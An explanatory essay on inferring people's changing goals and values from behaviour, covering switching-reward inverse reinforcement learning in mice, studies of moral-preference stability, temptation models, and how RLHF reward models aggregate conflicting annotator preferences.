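Some researchers still model change as smooth. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) object that a single label for each moment draws sharp boundaries where there are none and cannot describe a mouse that does two things at once. Their model instead mixes a shared set of patterns in proportions that can vary gradually. A mouse that grooms its side, for example, may be combining a grooming pattern with a turning pattern. The two views may both be right at different levels, since an animal could jump between goals and still move smoothly. People can also hold two goals at once, as Ana does if she takes a shift both for the money and to get home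 for dinner.

### Switches that depend on place and memory

In the model of Zhu and colleagues, a mouse is as likely to lose interest in water while in a distant corridor as just after drinking. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their method, SWIRL, the chance of switching goals depends on the mouse's location as well as its present goal. The reward for a place can also depend on where the mouse has just been, which is useful in this maze because a mouse that has drunk gains nothing by waiting at the port. Ke and colleagues simulated an animal that could drink only once per visit, and only the version of SWIRL with both additions recovered the animal's rewards accurately.

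SWIRL also removed the need to pick out similar trips. Earlier studies had used selected trips of about 20 steps, whereas Ke and colleagues cut the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps each. The method found three goals: water, home and exploration. For a mouse at the port during exploration, SWIRL assigned a reward of 1.0 to leaving and 0.4 to staying. Visits to the port consistently came near the end of a water segment, although the program had no information about the port's location. Simpler versions produced water segments in which the mouse never reached water.

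To remember one previous place, SWIRL treats each pair of places as a separate situation, which makes up to 127 × 127 = 16,129 situations. Each further step of memory multiplies the number again. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this with a small neural network that reads the path one step at a time and updates a running summary of it. At each step the network gives every goal a probability, and their method, PRISM, combines this with how well the goal explains the observed move:

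P(goal k is active) ∝ f(k) × π(k)

Here f(k) is the probability from the network and π(k) is the probability that a mouse with goal k would make that move. The rest of the procedure is expectation–maximisation again, with the network replacing the table of switching rates.

Sheng and colleagues first tried PRISM on a simulated agent that gets frustrated. The agent heads for one corner of a five-by-five grid and runs into barriers. A hidden counter tracks how many it has hit, and each one adds 15 percentage points to the chance that the agent gives up and turns back, up to 90 per cent. A method without memory cannot represent that rise. PRISM predicted the agent's moves best, and in a sample run its estimate of the active goal followed the hidden counter and changed sharply after repeated barriers.

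PRISM did less well at recovering what the agent wanted. The researchers compared the true worth of each square with its worth under the policy that each method had learned, so that a smaller error is better:

| Method | Error while heading for the corner | Error after giving up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

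PRISM performed only slightly better than the memoryless method, and a single fixed reward described the agent's first goal better than either. Predicting moves more accurately therefore did not always mean estimating the goal more accurately, even in a simulation designed around goals that switch.

On the thirsty mice, PRISM found the same three goals as SWIRL. Its test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single fixed reward function. In terms of probability, PRISM gave the moves that the mice actually made an average of about 52 per cent, SWIRL 48 per cent and the fixed reward 42 per cent. (These are geometric averages, which count a badly wrong prediction heavily.)

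The gap between PRISM and SWIRL may not be real, because PRISM's network uses the current move to infer which goal is active. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that always leads left and another that always leads right. When the mouse turns left, the network can assign the move to the first goal, and the model then gives that move a probability of 100 per cent, although a forecast made before the turn could do no better than 50 per cent. A score computed this way also tends to rise with each additional goal, and PRISM's rose from −0.65 with three goals to −0.52 with six. The gap between SWIRL and a fixed reward doesn't depend on PRISM's network, so it is better evidence that the mice's behaviour followed more than one pattern.

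### Too many explanations

These methods give the reward function progressively more freedom, which makes it easier to explain the same behaviour in several ways. Suppose a mouse runs ten steps down a corridor to the water port. It would make the same run whether it wanted water all along or had ten different goals in a row, each to be one step further down the corridor.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers every such account. If people follow the Boltzmann rule and foresee how their rewards will change, the reward functions that explain their behaviour are exactly those of the form

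r(s, a, t) = log π(a | s, t) + ν(s, t) − γ E[ν(s′, t + 1)]

Here π(a | s, t) is how often the person takes action a in situation s at time t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the situations s′ that might come next. ν(s, t) is the total reward the person expects from that point on. The observer cannot see these expectations, and the formula works for any values of ν. Setting ν to zero everywhere gives the account in which the mouse has ten goals.

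ν has one value for each situation when the reward function and behaviour stay fixed over time, but one for each situation at each moment when the reward can change. In a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, this raises the number of values that the data cannot determine from 25 to 1,250. More data would not help, because even an observer who knew exactly how often the person takes each action could not determine these values.

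The formula also shows that the four mouse methods leave out foresight. They assume that a mouse plans as if its present goal will last. People often plan for goals they do not have yet. Someone who packs a sandwich at eight in the morning may not be hungry, but expects to be at noon. A method that leaves out foresight has to infer that she already wanted food at eight.

An observer can narrow the choice by preferring simple explanations, for example by assuming that goals change as few times as possible. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the end of the record and finds the longest final stretch that one unchanging reward function can explain. It marks a switch where that stretch begins, then repeats this on the earlier part of the record. Shehab and colleagues proved that this always gives the smallest possible number of switches, and that the amount of computation grows manageably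 with the length of the record. For the mouse in the corridor, the algorithm picks the explanation with one goal.

The algorithm needs a great deal of data to find switches that are really there. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent whose reward function changed five times and averaged the results over ten different sets of rewards:

| Recorded paths | Average number of switches found |
| --- | --- |
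| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm attributes more of the changes in behaviour to sampling error and reports fewer switches. This is a cautious error, but no one will ever record 200,000 comparable days of Ana's life. Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed, so the mouse methods need only a few hundred paths. The assumption of few switches can also be wrong. Someone who briefly loses interest in a task and comes back to it has switched twice, but a method that favours fewer switches may find none.

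The other option is to assume that the changing rewards are all mixtures of a few shared features, similar to the goal maps in dynamic IRL, which the observer does not need to know in advance. Suppose each column of a table lists the rewards at one moment. If every column is a mixture of two features, the table has rank two, meaning that two independent columns are enough to build all the others. Finding the lowest possible rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise a related quantity that computers can handle efficiently. In a simulated grid with a home and a water source, their method recovered the two features more cleanly than dynamic IRL, though their method also had far more data.

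Even then, the features are not unique. If a home map and a water map explain the rewards, so do their sum and their difference, with suitably changed weights. Shehab and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by aligning their results with the true maps, which they could do only because they had created those maps themselves. Drago and colleagues found a similar ambiguity for choices with several objectives.

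### Evidence from people

Few studies have tried to follow people's changing rewards in this way, and those that exist cover very short periods. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people reach for a target. They considered seven quantities that a person might be minimising, including sudden changes in joint speed, and let the weight on each vary during the reach. A single pattern of changing weights accurately predicted the movements of different people in different postures. This is good evidence that the mathematics can work on human data, but the changing weights are part of how everyone reaches, so we can learn little from them about what anyone values.

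Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. They reduced the camera images to 2,048 typical scenes and the arm's movements to 32 typical actions. PRISM then divided the recordings into four phases without labels for them: moving towards or away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The phases were consistent across different objects and settings. The researchers chose the number of phases themselves. The fit kept improving up to six, the most they tried, but they settled on four because with more phases the segments became too short to name. The person steering the arm may have had only one goal throughout, such as putting a cup on a shelf, with approaching, grasping and carrying as steps towards it.

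When people object can also be informative. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop and redirect the arm at any time. Earlier methods learned mostly from the corrected path, on the assumption that the person prefers it to what the robot was about to do. Wang also used the seconds before the correction, assuming that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. Each assumption produces a set of comparisons, from which a program learns how much people value different robot movements.

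In preliminary runs, step-by-step comparisons with the corrected path were best for working out where the person wanted the object to go. The run-up to the correction was best for predicting when they would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the corrected path. A model that combined both sources did well on each task, and it did about as well on people whose corrections it had not been trained on. When Wang shuffled the order of the values leading up to a correction, the forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six models, so the order of events carries information that a simple collection of comparisons would lose.

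But Wang's model assumes that people's standard of what counts as good stays fixed, so their opinion of the robot falls because its behaviour gets worse. The experiment supports using the timing of corrections to learn preferences. A method for tracking preference drift could use the same signal, but Wang's method does not track drift. Wang also tested the learned values only on recorded corrections and did not use them to control a robot.

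### A goal or a habit?

When a model with several goals predicts behaviour better than a model with one, the behaviour has probably changed in a regular way, but the goal may not have changed. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and PRISM can give every action in every place its own reward, so they can describe any set of habits as goals without losing accuracy. If a mouse had learned a fixed series of turns and ran through it whenever it entered the maze, these methods would still produce a map that seemed to show the mouse wanted water. Dynamic IRL has a harder task because it must use a single number for each place to account for up to four different moves there.

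Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how easily a pattern of behaviour can be mistaken for a goal. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the researchers swapped the spouts once a mouse was choosing well. The program found three "intentions", which Zhu and colleagues named exploitation, disengagement and exploration. During exploitation, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. During disengagement, they chose more or less at random after a mistake and were right 64 per cent of the time. During exploration, they kept switching sides whatever happened and were right 56 per cent of the time. These labels describe how the mice tried to get water, which they may have wanted equally in all three.

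A mouse's behaviour can also change because it is learning. When Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips, they happened to leave out roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse, which removed much of this problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still finding out what works, whereas most earlier models of imperfect people assume a fixed way of acting. It may also help to group behaviour before asking what motivates it. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups whole records by what happened in them, then looks for a reward function for each group. This order lets an observer check whether the groups are real before deciding whether a goal or a habit produced them.

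One way to tell goals from habits is to compare the inferred rewards with data that the program did not use. Ke and colleagues did this with mice that wandered around an empty arena while a sensor tracked dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and learning. SWIRL found five patterns of behaviour, and for two of them the inferred rewards correlated with the dopamine signal at 0.40 and 0.48. This is encouraging, but the match was moderate and the researchers highlighted only the two strongest patterns. Dopamine may also help to form habits, so even a close match would not rule out habits.

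A more direct test would remove the reason for the goal. If trained mice drank their fill before they entered the maze, a goal of finding water should disappear at once, while a habit of running to the port should persist for a while. The second group of mice doesn't provide this test. Those mice were not thirsty, and dynamic IRL found no water map for them, but they never had a water port, so they had no chance to form the habit. In people, behaviour will often reflect a mixture of goals and habits. In the laboratory game with the changing goal, for example, players kept avoiding black circles after the circles had become harmless.

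Changing the route is another test. If someone blocks the usual corridor, a mouse that wants water should take the best detour, while a mouse with a fixed habit should go to the blocked corridor first. Shehab and colleagues ran a simulated version in which they learned rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in two altered grids. One had barriers, and the other had sticky squares that were hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods, so closer to zero is better:

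| Basis for the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Shehab and colleagues' rewards | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL's rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Copying the old behaviour | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The rewards that Shehab and colleagues inferred did almost as well as the true ones. In the test with barriers, however, copying the old behaviour worked better than using the rewards from dynamic IRL, even though the simulated agent had goals. A recovered map can therefore fail this test because the estimate is poor, so failure does not prove that the agent acts from habit. Success is more informative, because a list of habits gives no reason to expect the right detour.

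Theory also supports changing the surroundings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover a reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that two environments must meet. Predicting behaviour in a new environment may require less. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that, if the original environments differ enough, the recovered rewards will carry over even when the observer has not fully identified them.

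These results require the reward function to be the same in every environment, which is hard to ensure when goals shift. Researchers can deal with this in mice by making them equally thirsty before each trip and comparing the first few seconds. It is harder with Ana. Her employer might change the rota rules to find out whether she really wants Friday evenings at home. If she then starts working on Fridays, she may have cared only about getting first pick of next week's shifts, or she may have changed her mind about Fridays since.

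## How can a real change of values be told from noise, bias or new beliefs?

Suppose Ana takes shift A four weeks running and then shift B four weeks running, a record we can write as AAAABBBB. Her weight on pay may have fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, but three other explanations fit as well:

| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ana has no strong preference, and the two runs came up by chance | Her answers vary as much within a day as between weeks |
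| Temptation or another bias | She used to choose shifts a month ahead but now chooses on the morning itself, when an evening at home is hard to resist | She goes back to A when she has to choose ahead |
| New information | She learned that childcare during shift A costs more than the extra pay | She goes back to A when her employer pays for childcare |
| Changed values | Family time came to matter more to her | She also gives up pay for family time in other decisions |

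A constant bias would have affected all eight choices, so a bias can explain the record only if something triggered it halfway through, as the later deadline does here.

Anyone who wants to help Ana needs to know which explanation is right. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper on what people choose to find out before they decide, suggests that someone's earlier preferences seem the better standard for judging their welfare if the preferences shifted because the person gave in to temptation, but the later ones seem better if the shift followed an illness or the birth of a child.

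### What eight choices can show

Noise is the easiest rival to test, because it makes a numerical prediction. Ana picks the shift that her weights favour with probability 0.69, whether her weight on pay is 0.7 or 0.3. If her weight is 0.5 throughout, each choice is a coin toss. The probabilities of the whole record are therefore

switch after the fourth choice: 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.051

no change: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0039

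The switch fits about 13 times better. But this calculation is fair only if the observer knew before looking that any switch would come after the fourth choice and would be away from pay, perhaps because Ana had a baby that week. Without such knowledge, the switch could have come after any of the first seven choices and gone in either direction, which makes 14 possibilities:

| Switch after | Probability of the record if w falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | Probability if w rises from 0.3 to 0.7 |
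|---|---|---|
| 4 choices | 0.0514 | 0.0001 |
| 3 or 5 choices | 0.0231 each | 0.0002 each |
| 2 or 6 choices | 0.0104 each | 0.0004 each |
| 1 or 7 choices | 0.0047 each | 0.0009 each |

These add up to about 0.131. If all 14 are equally likely in advance, the average is 0.131 / 14 ≈ 0.0093, only about 2.4 times the probability if values had not changed. An observer who initially put the chance of a change in values at 10 per cent would raise it to 59 per cent if they knew the date and direction, but only to 21 per cent if they did not.

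Real records would usually be less tidy than AAAABBBB. Even if Ana's weight switched after the fourth choice, she would produce that exact sequence only 5 per cent of the time. On a typical record, each choice would multiply the odds of a switch by about 1.08, so an observer who knew the date of any switch would need about 60 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1.

Observing more choices of the same kind would not rule out new information as the reason Ana's behaviour changed. Suppose her weight on pay is still 0.7, but she now knows that childcare cuts the real pay score of shift A from 3 to about 0.71. Shift A then has a total score of 0.8 and shift B has 1.6, so she takes A with probability 0.31, the same as if her weight on pay had fallen to 0.3.

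### Asking the same question again

Researchers can measure noise directly by repeating a question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the details in a different order to make them harder to recognise. The first study had 19 usable participants and the second had 52.

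In the second study, participants almost never changed their minds about the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. On the three pairs that divided opinion, they departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answers throughout. Misclicks can't explain much of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

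Most of the changes came when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar weighted totals. The Boltzmann rule predicts this for someone whose weights never change. If one patient is ahead by 4.6 times the noise parameter σ, that person picks the other 1 per cent of the time, and if the lead is only 1.7 times σ, about 15 per cent of the time. Instability on hard cases is poor evidence of changing values. This instability is also a practical problem, because the questions that narrow down a person's weights fastest are the ones they find hardest to answer.

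The problem gets worse if the weights do change during questioning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who simplified, complicated or replaced their moral preferences partway through. A Bayesian program that chose each question based on earlier answers recovered well from these changes when there were few features to weigh. When there were many features and the change was drastic, it did no better than random questions, because it still relied on answers from before the change.

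Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80 per cent of pairs, not much more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of two different people. But when they simulated a chooser who followed one rule without error, even the predictions from models of this chooser matched on only about 88 per cent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could therefore come from fitting them to so few answers. A real person with fixed weights and ordinary noise would also fall short of 88 per cent, so the remaining gap does not establish that participants changed how they decided, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they did.

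### Four kinds of participant

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used the same task in a larger study, and analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in up to eight ways, including years of life gained, number of children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

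Participants departed from their own more common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and did so more often on harder comparisons. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so only 34 to 38 per cent of the time, rather than 50, because the researchers work out afterwards which answer was more common. People also changed their answers more if they spread their attention over many features or took longer to decide.

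Keswani and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. They split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their models.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
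| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their apparent weights changed a lot |

The researchers split people at the median, so about half would count as unstable on each measure however steady everyone was. The patterns within the groups are therefore more informative than the groups' sizes. People with stable answers seem to have relied increasingly on whatever mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, which would make the early answers a better guide, or that people may have worked out their views as they went along, which would favour the later ones. People with unstable answers but stable models may simply have weighed many things and faced more close calls. Those who were unstable on both measures may have approached each case anew or answered more randomly, and they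 decided faster than the group with stable models.

The evidence that this last group changed its weights is weaker than it seems. The researchers measured change by adding up the squared differences between consecutive sessions' estimated weights. That total never falls, so it would grow even if the estimates only fluctuated around a fixed average. Lower agreement between sessions further apart in time would be better evidence of drift. Agreement did fall with elapsed time, but the correlation was only −0.12.

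Prediction errors provide another test, since noise should make a person equally hard to predict next week and next month, whereas drift should make old data less useful over time. When Keswani and colleagues trained their model on the first, third or fourth session, its errors for the least stable group grew with the number of questions since training. The trend was not quite significant when they trained it on the second session. After training on the fourth session, though, only the fifth was left to predict, so the errors must have grown within one sitting of about 22 minutes, which tiredness explains more easily than a change of values does.

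Models trained on a single person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but this model was less accurate for every group. Neither gap shows that values changed, because random answers would also be hard to predict. The participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, and doctors might answer more consistently. Even five sessions took only about eight days on average, and the slow changes seen in the long-term panels would hardly show up in that time.

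### False beliefs and temptations

In the economic model that Rawat and Rust describe, the chooser's hidden reasons vary at random from one choice to the next. This fits a temporary reason, such as a sick child on one Tuesday, but not a lasting one, such as the childcare costs that Ana discovers in week four and remembers from then on. An analyst who uses such a model is liable to mistake the effect of those costs for a lower weight on pay.

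*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead describes a program that infers beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. A simulated person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The program considers many possible people, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe is open, how strongly they favour immediate rewards and how noisily they choose. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of these people probably took the observed route.

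The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value, or a similar fraction. Suppose a café meal is worth 15 and a donut 10. Three steps from the donut shop and four from the café, the donut counts for 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal for 15/5 = 3, so the person sets off for the café. Outside the donut shop, with the café still a step away, the donut counts for 10 and the meal for 7.5, so the person goes in, even though their tastes haven't changed. Someone who discounted every step by the same factor would never reverse their plans in this way.

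A person who sets off for the café but gives in and buys a donut on the way must value the meal at between 1.25 and 2 times the donut. If they valued it less, they would have headed for the donut shop from the start, and if they valued it more, they would have walked past. A person who foresees the temptation may take a longer route that avoids the donut shop, which is even clearer evidence of what they want.

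In one test, the program was given data on three trips. The person ended up at the donut shop on two and took the long way round to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent chose the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split. The result demonstrates well that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but it is weak evidence about what most people would infer.

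False beliefs add to the ambiguity. If the noodle shop on the long route is closed, the walker may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain routes like these without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Both the people and the program ranked explanations based on ordinary preferences or false beliefs above temptation, which explains the route only for a narrow range of tastes. When another 120 people first saw the walker go to the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation.

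### What people click and what they value

Social networks use people's past behaviour to decide which stories, adverts and contacts to show them. Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict behaviour well and still miss what someone values, and give the example of a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model that learns from clicks can make the same mistake, because a feed offers tempting items with no delay. If a short clip is worth 10 now and a long article is worth 15 one step later, the person in the last example clicks on the clip every time, because the delay reduces the article's value to 7.5. A program that learns only from clicks infers that the clip is worth more to them. If they had chosen the evening before, with the clip 24 steps away and the article 25, they would have chosen the article, which would have been worth 0.58 to them, compared with 0.40 for the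 clip.

Asking people to choose in advance is a useful check, as is watching for steps they take to avoid temptation, such as deleting an app or blocking a site. But when plans and clicks differ, the plans are not necessarily the better guide to what people value. People sometimes plan to read worthy articles that they would not enjoy or learn much from, and in those cases their clicks may be more accurate.

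Clicks can also change because of what the system shows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a program that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Purchases might switch from A to B after the advert, forming a pattern like AAAABBBB. This could mean that the advert gave people a new desire, or that their desires stayed the same and the advert made them choose badly.

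### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem is completely general. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes all of their biases. The observer sees only the actions. Suppose Ana always takes the shift with the higher pay. Each of these combinations explains everything she does:

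| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| As much pay as possible | As well as possible |
| As little pay as possible | As badly as possible |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what she is doing at each moment | By doing whatever she most wants at that moment |

Any reward function will fit Ana's behaviour if we choose the planner to match. Placing her in new situations would resolve many of the ambiguities in earlier sections, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all four explanations still predict her behaviour perfectly.

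Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule out the explanation in which Ana wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any complete explanation of Ana must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. The explanation in which she wants nothing consists of that program plus a brief note that she wants nothing, so it is about as simple as a complete explanation can be.

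A sensible account of her values and biases probably takes longer to write. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment on anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong such effects are, and why this one seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that every sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are informal. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the true account were the simplest of all, we could reverse both the wants and the planner with two minus signs, and the result would be almost equally simple. (This holds for ordinary programming languages, though someone could design one in which the true account happened to be very short.)

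Choosing the reversed account would be a serious mistake, because a program that relied on it would help Ana to earn as little as possible, the opposite of what she wants. The argument also applies to changes over time. If a change in values can explain a record of behaviour, so can a change in the planner with the values staying the same.

### Assumptions that narrow it down

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They don't have to be very strong. For example, most of us would assume that Ana is not trying to be poor. But judgments about rationality differ between cultures, between people and even in the same person on different days,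 so programmers can't simply copy them from whoever is available.

One such assumption is a limit on how badly people choose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer sets in advance how far from optimal each person's choices may be, then keeps only the reward functions that fit everyone within those limits. Suppose Ana takes shift A, which is worth 4w − 2 points more to her than shift B, where w is her weight on pay. If we assume she never gives up more than 0.4 points by choosing badly, w must be at least 0.4. If we allow her to give up 2 points, w could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer is therefore only as reliable as the limit, which does not come from the data.

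Another idea is to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it on 12 types of simulated people who moved around grids to collect rewards. Some were shortsighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The program inferred the rewards from their behaviour, and the researchers then measured how much of the best possible reward it could earn by acting on what it had inferred:

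| What the program assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| It learns how people plan from tasks where it knows what they want | 90% |
| It starts by assuming that people plan well, then adjusts | 86% |
| It learns wants and planning together from a random start | 3% |

As we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the program learned almost nothing useful about people's wants when it did not assume that they were reasonably good at getting what they want. Learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption when every program used the same kind of neural network to plan, but the network planned poorly. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98 per cent of the possible reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the programs that learned. The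 exact calculation still earned 96 or 97 per cent when people gave in to temptation without making random errors, but only 9 per cent when they followed the Boltzmann rule. In these grids, ignoring noise could do far more harm than ignoring temptation.

Shah and colleagues also had to assume that a person has the same biases in similar tasks, and they did not test real people. A bias can even help an observer who understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about those rewards. An overoptimistic person heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which is larger. An observer who misunderstands the bias will still get an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard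 model can find a well-defined reward function even when people do not behave as it assumes, but that function may not be their own.

### Evidence beyond choices

It may also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls, which means she matches his bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour. We would still have to be sure that the part labelled "cards" really represented cards, and nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

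For people, telling these apart requires other evidence, such as how long they hesitate, what they choose in advance, how they respond to new facts and what reasons they give. Keswani and colleagues concluded that even choices collected over several sessions did not show why individuals had changed, and they recommend collecting reasons as well. Giving reasons is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, but this evidence allows weaker assumptions. Suppose Ana had a baby just before her fifth choice. She still takes shift B when her employer pays for childcare, chooses it a month ahead as readily as on the morning itself, turns down overtime and says that she wants to be at home more. To conclude that her values have changed, we need only assume that she usually means what she says and does not systematically act against her own wishes.

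## How well do preference-trained AI systems cope with conflicting and changing preferences?

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences usually know much less about the people involved than an observer who has followed Ana for months knows about her. Typically, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company pools thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, fits the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while keeping its writing fairly close to how it wrote before. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and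 trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

The reward model is given the prompt and the answers, but usually not who chose between them, when, or by what standard. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the usual formula assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. If one annotator cares most about accuracy and another about kindness, or if one of them later changes her mind, the model still has to fit a single score to all their choices.

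### What a single score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the value dimension they had in mind or the day of the week. They prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its rivals.

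Suppose a chatbot can advise Ana to work every evening shift, two a week or none. In 60 per cent of her comparisons, she is short of money and prefers working every shift to working two, and two to none. In the other 40 per cent, she prefers two to none, and none to every shift.

| Advice | Wins against "every" | Wins against "two" | Wins against "none" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
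| Two evenings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No evenings | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model gives "two" the highest score, although Ana prefers "every" 60 per cent of the time. This may be a sensible compromise, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours answers that no group strongly objects to. But it is the wrong advice in a month when Ana needs the money. The ranking also depends on which answers are in the data. Ana never prefers "none" to "two", yet removing "none" makes "every" win by 60 to 40. If the 60 and 40 per cent were two groups of annotators, the larger group could get its favourite answer by pretending to like "two" least.

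Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If the information is worth −1 point to each of these users, who make up 80 per cent of the total, and 20 points to each of the rest, including it would bring an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But the model learns to leave it out because most users preferred the other answer. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooling does less harm when the hidden context is noise that affects all answers in the same random way, because the model's ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit.

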